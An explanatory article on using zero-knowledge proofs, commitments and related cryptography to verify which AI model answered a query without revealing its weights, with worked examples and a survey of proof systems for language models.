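# Proving properties of an AI model without revealing it: zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation

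## What does it mean to prove something about a model without showing it?

A neural network, the type of program behind today's language models, computes its answers from a long list of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. Companies that sell access to such models mostly keep the weights secret, so customers send questions over the internet and get only answers back. An outsider who wants to know something about the model, such as its score on a safety test or whether it is the model advertised, has to rely largely on the company's word. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation are cryptographic methods that let the company prove a chosen fact about its model, in a way the outsider can check, while keeping the weights secret.

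Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March and finds it acceptable, and the developer starts selling it in April. In June the evaluator wants to know whether customers are still using the March model, but the developer refuses to hand over the weights, because anyone who has them can run and copy the model. Cryptographers call the developer the prover, the party that holds the secret and makes the proof, and the evaluator the verifier, the party that checks the proof.

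### Why the answers alone are weak evidence

The evaluator could put questions to the June model and compare its answers with those from March. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods of this kind for catching a seller who advertises one model and serves a cheaper one, such as a smaller model of the same family or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits and so needs less memory. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 answers per version to tell original models from their quantised copies were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction to claim another name often prevented even that. On the smaller models, a statistical comparison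 of the answers had a below 20% chance of detecting a real swap.

A dishonest provider can also recognise likely audit questions, send those to the genuine model and route all other traffic to a cheaper one. Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each fragment of text, give stronger evidence, but in March 2025 four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues compared did not return them.

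Tests of this kind can also wrongly flag honest providers. According to *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model runs behind a coding service, existing methods compare the service with the claimed model in a single reference configuration. An honest provider who changes the standing instructions or the sampling settings may then look like one who has swapped the model. Outside auditors would have difficulty telling the two apart. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes them as typically seeing only the ordinary user interface, with no access to the provider's logs.

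### Commitments and Merkle trees

The evaluator first needs something from March that the developer cannot change afterwards, and a commitment provides it. A commitment is a short published value that fixes secret data, here the weights, without revealing them. It is usually compared to a locked box that the developer hands over while keeping the key, so the evaluator cannot look inside and the developer cannot replace the contents.

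In practice the box is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two files that give the same result. The developer adds a long random string to the weights, hashes the two together and publishes the result. The developer cannot later produce different weights that match the published value (cryptographers call this property binding), and a reader cannot work out the weights from it (hiding). If the developer were secretly serving a well-known open model and left out the random string, anyone could find out by hashing each public model and looking for a match.

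If the developer commits to a file with a single hash, the verifier needs the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree, for which Ralph Merkle filed a patent in 1979, lets the verifier check one part without the rest. For a file split into eight blocks, the developer hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one. The last value, called the root, is the commitment. To open only block 3, the developer sends that block with the hash of block 4, the combined hash for blocks 1 and 2, and the combined hash for blocks 5 to 8. The verifier recombines them and checks that the result matches the root. The number of hashes sent grows very slowly with the size of the file. A list of a million entries requires 20, or 640 bytes. An entry that is easy to guess needs its own random string, for the same reason as before.

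A commitment proves very little by itself. The published value fixes which weights the developer had in March, but it doesn't show that those weights produced the answers given in June. The developer still has to prove that, without revealing the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An ordinary proof reveals more than the fact it proves. Drawing a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once proves that such a trip exists, but it also reveals the route. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, asked how much knowledge a proof must convey, and introduced proofs that convey nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The full definitions are in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). In these proofs, the prover and verifier exchange messages and flip coins, and the verifier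 accepts a tiny chance of error. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, described the result as "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain)" evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than negligible probability, even by breaking the rules. Zero knowledge means that if the statement is true, the verifier learns nothing beyond that fact, even by breaking the rules.

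Goldwasser and colleagues defined "learns nothing" using what cryptographers now call a simulator. This is a program that does not have the secret but can still produce, in reasonable time, records of the conversation that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. If a simulator exists for every way a verifier might behave, the verifier could have produced such a record without talking to the prover, so the conversation lets it compute nothing that it could not have computed before.

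### A worked example

One of the two protocols in the 1989 paper is small enough to do by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 77, which means that only the remainder after division by 77 counts. The prover claims that 23 is a square. She knows that 10² = 100 = 77 + 23, so 10 is a root of 23, and she wants to keep the root to herself. (With 77 anyone can find it by trying all the numbers. In real use the modulus has hundreds of digits and nobody without its prime factors knows an efficient way to find roots.) Each round goes as follows:

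1. The prover picks a random number r that has no factor in common with 77 and sends u = r².
2. The verifier flips a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads the prover sends w = r. On tails she sends w = 10r.
4. The verifier checks that w² = u on heads, or that w² = 23u on tails.

| Round | Prover picks r | Sends u | Coin | Sends w | Verifier's check, modulo 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | heads | 6 | 6² = 36 |
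| 2 | 9 | 4 | tails | 13 | 13² = 15 = 23 × 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 71 | tails | 73 | 73² = 16 = 23 × 71 |

Suppose the claim were false and 23 had no root. Then u and 23u could not both have roots, because dividing one root by the other would give a root of 23. A cheat can therefore answer at most one side of the coin, and she has to send u before the coin lands, so she passes each round with a chance of at most 1/2. Her chance of passing m rounds is at most 1/2^m, which is less than one in a thousand for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty. Goldwasser and colleagues run as many rounds as the modulus has binary digits.

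The simulator first decides on tails and picks w = 13, then computes the u that fits by dividing 13² by 23 modulo 77. This gives u = 4, which produces the second row of the table without using the number 10. A live prover cannot do this, since she must commit to u before she learns the result of the coin flip. A dishonest verifier might choose heads or tails based on u instead of flipping a coin, but this does not help it. The simulator can guess the choice, discard the attempt if the guess is wrong, and try again, which takes two attempts per round on average. Since anyone could have forged the record, it reveals nothing about the secret and does not convince anyone who was not there.

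Small mistakes destroy the protection. If the prover used the same r in two rounds and the coin fell once on each side, the verifier would hold both r and 10r, and could divide them to get the secret, 10. Other protocols look safe but may not be. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a simple way to prove the opposite claim, that a number y has no root. The verifier sends a mixture of random squares and random squares multiplied by y, and the prover says which are which. An honest verifier learns nothing, because it made the mixture and already knows the answer. But a dishonest verifier can include the number 42 and find out whether it is a square, which the verifier may have had no way to compute. Goldwasser and colleagues built a more careful protocol for that claim.

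### From squares to neural networks

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs can cover claims about language models as well as roots modulo 77. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that a computer can check quickly when given some piece of evidence. "Weights that fit this commitment produce this answer to this question" is such a statement. The weights are the evidence, and anyone who had them could run the model to check the claim.

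Their method uses the locked boxes again. The prover claims that she can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. She shuffles the three colours at random, locks the colour of each point in its own box and hands over all the boxes. The verifier picks one line, she opens the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. Because she reshuffles the colours before each round, the pairs the verifier sees carry no information about her colouring. If no proper colouring exists, at least one of the m lines will fail the check, so the verifier has a chance of at least 1/m of catching her in each round. After m² rounds, the chance that a cheat goes undetected is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is roughly e^(−m). For a network with 20 lines, that is a chance of about one in 800 million after 400 rounds.

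Any NP statement can be translated into a colouring problem, so this method can in principle prove any of them, but it is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Practical systems use algebra that spreads a single false step so widely that almost any random check exposes it. Many also remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover derives the verifier's random choices from a hash of her own messages, and the proof becomes a single file that anyone can check later, which suits a developer with many customers. If the file is short and checking it takes much less work than repeating the original computation, cryptographers call it a SNARK. A SNARK is zero-knowledge only if its designers build that in.

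### Spot checks

The sum behind the colouring protocol is useful outside cryptography too. If a fraction f of some items is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false item is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose the developer has recorded a million answers from June in a Merkle tree and published the root, but 1% of the answers came from a different model. The evaluator picks 300 at random, and the developer must open those entries and prove each one. With f = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula doesn't include the size of the list, so 300 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million.

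Spot checks do much worse against rare cheating. If only one answer in a thousand is false, the same 300 checks catch the cheating 26% of the time, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 checks to catch it 95% of the time. A single false answer in a million will almost certainly get through. Spot checks therefore work well against a seller who swaps models in bulk to save money, but poorly when one bad answer is enough to do the harm. The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the list before learning which entries the evaluator would pick. A provider who recognises audit questions in advance breaks this assumption. Publishing the root before the evaluator picks restores it for the answers on the list.

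### Three families of tools

Zero-knowledge proofs belong to the first of three families, proofs about a secret computation. In this family, one party has the secret, runs the computation and proves to others that the result is right.

The second family is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a common result without revealing their inputs to each other. It goes back to Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), which described how two millionaires could find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth, and then generalized the problem to any number of people and any function of their inputs. The evaluator needs this family if the test questions and the weights are both secret.

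The third is hardware attestation. A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip, runs the model and signs a statement identifying the code it is running. The verifier must trust the manufacturer's claim that the isolation holds.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) roughly rates the overhead as low for trusted hardware, high for multi-party computation and moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. Only the proofs are rated "strong" for what a verifier can check. For large language models, "moderate" seems too low a rating for the proofs' overhead, which Cai and colleagues call substantial. Multi-party computation is rated lower for what a verifier can check because a basic protocol does not stop participants from entering false inputs. Either of Yao's millionaires could enter a false number, and a developer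 could likewise bring the wrong weights to a joint test unless the protocol also checks them against a commitment.

### The statement and the claim

Peng and colleagues write the basic statement about a model's answer as an equation, f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where x is the question, ŷ the answer and θ the secret weights. The prover shows that she has weights that satisfy it. This alone proves almost nothing, because for nearly any answer, one can construct weights that produce it. The statement becomes useful when it also requires that θ match the commitment from March. The evaluator must also know that the commitment belongs to the model it tested, which requires proofs that the test answers came from weights matching the same commitment.

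The evaluator wanted to know whether customers are getting the same model, and "the same" can mean several things. A statement about the exact weights rules out a quantised copy, even one the evaluator would have accepted. But it still allows the developer to change the standing instructions or remove a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and either change may matter more to customers than rounding the weights. A stricter statement could also fix the instructions, filter and sampling settings, but then the developer would need a new commitment, and perhaps a new evaluation, after every honest update. Cryptography can't determine which statement the evaluator should ask for. A proof covers one precisely written statement, which somebody has to choose before the prover can start.

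## How is a neural network's computation turned into a proof?

To prove that an answer came from the committed weights, the developer has to prove the arithmetic that produced it. Today's language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into fragments called tokens, turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a stack of similar layers. One layer works roughly as follows:

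1. Normalise each row, so that its numbers have a standard size.
2. Multiply the rows by three weight matrices, which gives the queries, keys and values.
3. Multiply the queries by the keys, which gives a score for how relevant each token is to each other token.
4. Turn each row of scores into fractions that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
5. Mix the values in those proportions, and multiply the result by another weight matrix.
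6. Normalise again, multiply by a large weight matrix, apply an activation function (a fixed curve applied to each number separately), and multiply by a last weight matrix.

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time when a model runs normally, but proving it takes fairly little computation. Most of the difficulty in a proof comes from softmax, normalisation and the activation function, which take up only a small part of that time.

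### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

A shortcut named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds lets a verifier check a matrix product with much less work than computing it. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. Br is (17, 23), so A(Br) is (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), so the check passes. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145), so the check fails.

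Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 50 million.

A wrong C can still pass by chance. Suppose one entry of C is wrong. For any choice of the other entries of r, at most one value of the entry that multiplies the wrong one makes the two sides agree. So if the verifier draws each entry of r at random from p possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

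The prover must also fix C before she learns r. If she knew that r would be (1, 2), she could replace the second row of C with (45, 49), because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143.

The verifier needs all three matrices to run Freivalds' check, and one of them contains the secret weights, so the check alone does not solve the developer's problem. But the proof systems below use the same idea of testing a large claim at a random point.

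### From decimals to a finite field

The bound of 1/p assumes exact arithmetic on a set of p numbers. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order of the steps affects the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for large language models, lists this among the obstacles to proving what a server does. The result can change with the program that runs on the chip, the number of requests the server handles together, and the order in which it adds numbers. If this changes one token, every later token can change too.

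Most systems therefore quantise the model first. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), a proof system for the small language model GPT-2, replaces each real number x with an integer q using x = S(q − z), where S is the scale and z is the integer that stands for zero. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, the number 0.37 becomes 37 and −1.25 becomes −125. The product of these integers is −4,625 on a scale of 0.0001, so the prover has to divide by 100 and round to return to the original scale. The result is −46, which stands for −0.46 instead of the exact −0.4625.

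The integers then become elements of a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. A negative number such as −125 becomes p − 125. The prime has to be much larger than any number in the computation, because a result that wrapped around past p would look like a different number. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), which most of this section follows, uses a prime of at least roughly 2^(2λ) for λ bits of security, or about 2^256 at the common level of 128 bits.

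The proof then covers the integer version of the model. If the developer serves the floating-point version, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers use.

Coarser rounding can reduce the computation needed for a proof. Li, Liang and Dong, in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, recommend models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. A matrix product then consists only of additions and subtractions, and the prover can skip the zeros. They estimate theoretically that this would make proving such layers 45 times faster. The model has to be trained for such weights, so a developer can't simply apply the method to an existing model.

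### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990, lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum has a certain value. To use it on a matrix product, the prover and verifier first treat each matrix as a formula.

Number the rows and columns of A from 0. The formula Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the entries of A when x and y are 0 or 1. For example, Ã(1, 0) = 3 is the first entry of the second row. The formula also has values at other points, such as Ã(2, 4) = 9. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of A. For the other two matrices it is

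B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

If two matrices differ in even one entry, their extensions differ at almost every point of a large field, so one random point tests all the entries at once. If C really is the product of A and B, then for every u and v

C̃(u, v) = Ã(u, 0) · B̃(0, v) + Ã(u, 1) · B̃(1, v).

Suppose the verifier picks u = 2 and v = 3. C̃(2, 3) is 100, so the prover must show that the two terms on the right add up to 100. She replaces the 0 and 1 with a variable X and sends the polynomial g(X) = Ã(2, X) · B̃(X, 3) = 40 + 18X + 2X². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. He then picks another random number, say 4, and checks that g(4) matches Ã(2, 4) · B̃(4, 3).

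A cheat who changed the 50 in C to 51 would have to defend a sum of 106. She could send a false polynomial with the right sum, but it would almost certainly fail at the random point:

| | True product | Product with 51 |
|---|---|---|
| C̃(2, 3) | 100 | 106 |
| Polynomial the prover sends | 40 + 18X + 2X² | 40 + 18X + 8X² |
| g(0) + g(1) | 100 | 106 |
| g(4) | 144 | 240 |
| Ã(2, 4) · B̃(4, 3) | 9 × 16 = 144 | 9 × 16 = 144 |

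Larger matrices need more rounds. If the sum has 4,096 terms, the prover numbers them with 12 binary digits b₁, …, b₁₂ and claims that

H = Σ g(b₁, …, b₁₂),

where the sum runs over every combination of zeros and ones. The protocol then removes one digit per round:

1. The prover sends g₁(X), which is the same sum with X in place of b₁. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H and sends a random number r₁.
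2. The prover sends g₂(X), the sum with r₁ in place of b₁ and X in place of b₂. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and sends a random r₂.
3. They continue in the same way until no digits remain. The verifier then checks that g₁₂(r₁₂) equals g(r₁, …, r₁₂).

A prover who starts with a false sum has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the random number exposes the lie unless it lands on one of these. If it does not, the prover faces a new false claim in the next round, and so on to the end. With ℓ rounds, she succeeds with a chance of at most

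ℓd / p.

For the matrix product, ℓ is 12 and d is 2, so the bound is 24/p. The first random point, u and v, adds another 24/p, for a total of 48/p. This is negligible for a prime near 2^256, but for a prime near 2^31, which computers handle much faster, it is about one in 45 million, and a cheat could try that many times. Designers who use small primes therefore draw the random numbers from a larger field that is an extension of the small one.

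The prover does little work here because after each round she can merge pairs of entries in her table, which halves its size. Sun and colleagues estimate that proving the product of an m × n matrix and an n × k matrix takes her about mn + nk steps in total, while computing the product takes about mnk. Qu and colleagues reduced the work further by skipping the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two, and by reusing products of the small quantised numbers.

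### Polynomial commitments

In the last line of the table, the verifier needs B̃(4, 3). He cannot compute this value himself because B contains the secret weights, and he has no reason to trust the prover's claim that it is 16. Opening one entry of a Merkle tree would not help, since B̃(4, 3) depends on all the entries of B.

A polynomial commitment solves this. The developer commits to the weights once, in advance. The verifier can later choose any point, and the developer returns the extension's value at that point with a short proof that it is consistent with the commitment. In the first section's example, the commitment would be the value the developer published in March.

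Sun and colleagues use a scheme called Hyrax, which works on elliptic curves, mathematical groups in which certain calculations are very hard to reverse. The developer commits to each row of the matrix separately. Adding the commitments to two rows gives a commitment to the sum of the rows, so the verifier can combine rows without seeing them.

For the point (4, 3), the verifier needs −3 times the first row of B plus 4 times the second. Applying those multipliers to the two row commitments gives him a commitment to the combined row. The prover knows this row is −3 × (5, 6) + 4 × (7, 8) = (13, 14). She then proves that −2 times its first entry plus 3 times its second is 16, which is B̃(4, 3).

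Hyrax needs only 4,096 row commitments for a matrix with 16.8 million weights. The size of the commitment and the verifier's work grow with the square root of the number of weights, while the proof of the value grows only with the logarithm of that number. Hyrax also needs no trusted setup, a step in some other schemes that creates a secret someone must destroy.

A proof can still leak information about the weights when they are hidden in a commitment, so the commitment alone doesn't make it zero-knowledge. In the example, the prover sent the polynomial 40 + 18X + 2X², whose coefficients depend on B. A verifier who collected many such polynomials could learn about the weights. Designers prevent this by adding random polynomials that mask the real ones. Sun and colleagues say the masking adds negligible work, and Qu and colleagues say it can be added to their protocol.

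### Why softmax, normalisation and activation functions are awkward

A finite field supports addition and multiplication, but a transformer also has to divide, round, compare numbers, take square roots and compute exponentials. Division in a finite field gives different results from ordinary division. Modulo 7, for example, 1 divided by 2 is 4 instead of 0.5, because 2 × 4 = 8 = 1. Comparison fails as well, because modulo a prime p, −1 is the same number as p − 1, the largest in the field.

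Earlier systems imitated these operations with long chains of additions and multiplications. According to Qu and colleagues, one of them needed thousands of separate relations to prove division and exponentials. Their own system has the prover supply the result and prove only that it is right. For x divided by y and rounded to z, it is enough to show that

y(2z − 1) ≤ 2x < y(2z + 1).

To prove that 17 divided by 5 rounds to 3, the prover shows that 25 ≤ 34 < 35, which is 2.5 ≤ 17/5 < 3.5 multiplied by 10. To claim that the answer is 4, the prover would have to show that 35 ≤ 34, which is false. Rounded square roots are proved with similar inequalities. Normalisation involves a mean, a variance and a square root, and the usual method rounds after each. Qu and colleagues merge the three roundings into one, which leaves two fewer inequalities to prove and never increases the rounding error.

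The prover still has to prove an inequality in a field that has no order. She does this by showing that the difference between the two sides appears in a public table of small whole numbers, from 0 up to a limit. A negative difference would become a number near p, which is not in the table.

### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument proves that every number in a secret list appears in a public table. The version in *zkLLM*, called tlookup, relies on an identity between fractions. If S is the secret list, T is the table and mⱼ counts how often the table's entry Tⱼ occurs in the list, then

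Σ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ)

for every X at which no denominator is zero. If any number in S is missing from T, no choice of counts makes the two sides equal as formulas.

For the list (2, 0, 2, 3) and the table (0, 1, 2, 3), the counts are 1, 0, 2 and 1. At X = 1, the left side is 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 and the right side is 1 + 2/3 + 1/4, and both equal 23/12. The prover commits to the list and the counts before the verifier picks a random X, because a prover who already knew X could choose false counts that made the two sides equal at that point. They then use sum-check to compare the two sides. Sun and colleagues chose this identity because a graphics chip can compute all the fractions at the same time, whereas older lookup methods work through the list in sequence.

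The same method can prove that the prover applied a function correctly. The table then holds pairs of an input and its output. To check the input and output together, the verifier picks a random number α, and the prover shows that each of its inputs plus α times the corresponding output appears in the table once the table's pairs are combined in the same way.

The main limit is the size of the table. A table for a function with 32-bit inputs would need about 4.3 billion entries, but the prover can often split each input into two halves and use two tables of 65,536 entries instead. Peng and colleagues describe a scheme that cuts inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. *NanoZK* (2026), another system for language models, uses tables with 16-bit inputs for softmax, normalisation and two common activation functions. It reports that these tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts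 text, by less than 0.0001.

### Softmax and zkAttn

Softmax takes a row of scores, computes the exponential of each, and divides each exponential by their sum. Each output depends on every score in the row, so a table covering all possible rows would be too large to build. Sun and colleagues designed a protocol, zkAttn, that avoids needing such a table in three steps.

The first step removes the division. Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the result of softmax, so the prover can subtract a constant that makes the exponentials add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the constant is about 2.41. The shifted scores are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and their exponentials are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

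The second step replaces one large table with several small ones. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so

exp(−2.41) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.01).

The prover looks up each digit in its own table and multiplies the results, so three tables of ten entries each replace one table of a thousand. To save more work, the system uses zero when a high digit is not zero, because the result would be very close to zero, and uses 1 as the table value for the lowest digits.

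The third step checks the constant, 2.41. Proving it correct directly would require a logarithm, another awkward function, so the prover shows only that each row of outputs adds up to 1. If she had subtracted a constant that was too small by 0.1, the row would add up to about 1.105 and fail the check. Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept sums within a small margin of 1, so a cheating prover could still shift the results slightly.

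Two popular activation functions, GELU and SwiGLU, use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve equal to softmax on the pair (z, 0). Sun and colleagues can therefore reuse zkAttn for them. Qu and colleagues instead replace GELU with their own approximation, which is easier to prove. The two systems would thus prove slightly different functions for the same model, and an evaluator needs to check that the approximation has not changed the model's behaviour.

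### Linking the layers

Proving each step separately doesn't prove the whole computation if the prover can change the numbers between steps. For example, she could correctly prove one matrix product and then start the next step from numbers other than its output.

Sun and colleagues link the steps by working backwards from the output, a method taken from the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier picks a random point on the output's extension. Sum-check reduces the claim about that point to one claim about the last weight matrix and one about the numbers multiplied by it. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The other numbers are the output of the activation function. A lookup connects them to the function's input, which is the output of an earlier matrix product. The process repeats through every layer back to the prompt,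 which the verifier already has.

In the original GKR protocol, each step can read only from the step before it, so weights needed at a later step would have to pass through every step before it. Qu and colleagues use a later variant in which any step can read the committed data directly. Their prover commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for all customers, but must commit to the rounded intermediate results separately for every question.

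*NanoZK* proves each layer separately and links the proofs by requiring the committed output of one layer to match the committed input of the next. A prover can therefore prove only some of the layers, and *NanoZK* includes a way to rank them by how much a disturbance in each would affect the result. It describes the ranking as an efficiency tool, not a cryptographic guarantee, because auditing selected layers can't guarantee that the others were computed correctly.

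The amount of data is large in any design. *Sable* reports that for one sequence of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and prove about 700 billion lookups. That is more than 40 million lookups per token.

### From one token to a whole answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, processing the prompt and all the tokens it has written so far to produce the next one. A straightforward proof would repeat this computation for every token. For a prompt of 10 tokens and an answer of 100, the model would process texts of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 109 tokens, or 5,950 positions in total. Ordinary servers avoid the repetition by storing earlier results in memory, but proving that a program read and wrote its memory correctly takes a lot of computation.

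*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by certifying the finished sequence instead of the process that produced it. This works because such a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so one pass over the 109 positions of the complete text produces all 100 predictions. The proof then has to show that each token in the answer is the one the model would have chosen at that point.

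If the server always takes the highest-scoring token, the prover can show this by comparing scores. Many services instead pick at random among the likely tokens. A provider who could choose the random seed might try thousands of seeds until the model gave the answer the provider wanted, and still produce a valid proof. *Sable* therefore defines the statement to be proved using a seed that the provider did not choose.

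Gailly and colleagues call *DeepProve* the first system to verify full inference efficiently. They describe *zkGPT* as a partial implementation for a single token and *zkLLM* as limited to components such as softmax. Sun and colleagues, however, say that *zkLLM* proves the entire inference process, and its design does include the matrix products, normalisation and activation functions. The disagreement seems to be partly about whether inference means one pass through the model or a complete answer. Several of the *DeepProve* researchers work for Lagrange, which develops the system commercially. *DeepProve* says that the verifier needs the model's input and output, the commitment to the model, and verification keys from a one-time setup.

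### Removing the interaction

So far the verifier has had to send a random number in every round. The prover can instead derive these numbers from a hash of her own messages. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transformation, after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who proposed it in 1986.

In the Freivalds example, the prover could cheat when she knew r in advance. If r is the hash of A, B and C together, changing C also changes r, so she can only guess at a false C that will pass the check. She can try many guesses in private, which is another reason to use a large field.

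If she hashed only A and B, she could compute r first and then choose a false C to fit it. Programmers have made this kind of mistake by leaving the statement out of the hash, which has led to real attacks on proof systems. The transformation also works only when the verifier sends only public random numbers. Qu and colleagues note that one family of competing systems, based on a technique called VOLE, cannot use it.

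Even for a correct implementation, the standard security proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, but a real hash function is a short program that anyone can run. Cryptographers had known for decades that this difference could make a protocol insecure, but their only examples were protocols they had designed to fail.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found an attack on a standard protocol that combines GKR with a polynomial commitment. For any hash function, they could construct a computation for which the verifier accepts a false result. The computation includes a copy of the hash function, so it can work out the "random" point that the verifier will use. It then produces an output that agrees with the false one at exactly that point. They also showed how to rewrite almost any computation so that it gives the same results but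 contains a hidden way to prove false ones.

The attack requires a prover who can choose or rewrite the computation. An ordinary transformer doesn't contain a hash function, so a proof about a fixed, public transformer is not an obvious target. But a developer who supplies its own compiled version could in principle hide something in it, so the evaluator has reason to inspect that version. Zero-knowledge virtual machines seem more vulnerable because they prove the execution of whatever program the prover supplies.

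Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping the computation too shallow to include the hash function, for instance by committing to some of the intermediate results. They call the security of such countermeasures an open question, and nobody has shown that this one is enough. Qu and colleagues already use a similar approach to gain speed. Polyhedra, a company whose proof system used a similar protocol, added protections after Khovratovich and colleagues reported the attack.

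The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in the blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result was exciting in theory, but he did not expect it to lead to practical attacks and considered the circumstances it needs still highly contrived. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained the result in a series on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering. In *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), he warned that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice, though *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* still describes the weaknesses as theoretical. The two views are compatible, and none of these posts reports an attack on a proof about a language model, but it is now clearer that the security of these proofs depends on nobody having found one.

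### Missing constraints

A more ordinary danger is a mistake in the circuit, which is the list of constraints the prover must show are satisfied. If engineers leave out a constraint, the verifier can accept false results even though the cryptography works correctly.

An example from *zkLLM* shows how one missing check can let a prover cheat. After a matrix product, the prover has to divide each number by a scaling factor and round it. If the factor is 10 and the number is 237, the right answer is 24 with a remainder of −3. The prover has to prove that 237 = 10 × 24 − 3 and that the remainder lies between −5 and 4. If an engineer leaves out the check on the remainder, the prover can claim that the answer is 90 with a remainder of −663, since 10 × 90 − 663 is also 237. By repeating this wherever she likes, she could steer the model towards an answer of her choice while using the genuine, committed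 weights.

The check on the row sums in softmax is just as important. Without it, the prover could multiply a whole row of attention by any factor she liked by choosing which constant to subtract.

Normal testing does not reveal such mistakes. An honest prover satisfies the missing constraint anyway, so every honest proof still passes. The verifier can't notice the 90 either, because the intermediate numbers are hidden. To find the gap, someone has to read the circuit, or feed it false numbers and see whether the verifier accepts them. Sun and colleagues assume that the model's structure is public and only the weights are secret, so the developer could publish the circuit for outsiders to test in this way.

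## What does it cost to prove a language model's answer?

If outsiders have tested the circuit and found no gaps, the developer can attach a proof to an answer from June, and the evaluator can check it against the commitment from March. A valid proof of inference shows that the committed weights produced this answer from this prompt, which rules out both a silent switch to another model and tampering on the way to the customer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), someone with access to the server could alter the model's output, and the altered text would still read like a competent reply.

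*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers themselves have reason to want such proofs, which can expose an employee or intruder who has changed the deployed model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic thinks regulators who allow only approved models could also use them.

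Customers have to get the commitment from someone other than the seller, because a seller who offers a cheap model under the name of an expensive one could commit to the cheap model and produce valid proofs about it. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that a proof covers only the tokens selected for checking, so the rest of the reply could come from any source. A customer who wants to know whether the answer is correct or safe needs other tests. The proof also doesn't hide the customer's prompt from the provider.

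### The cost since 2024

ZKML, a compiler by Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, took 67 minutes in 2024 to prove one run of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that proves about 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion weights on a single graphics chip.

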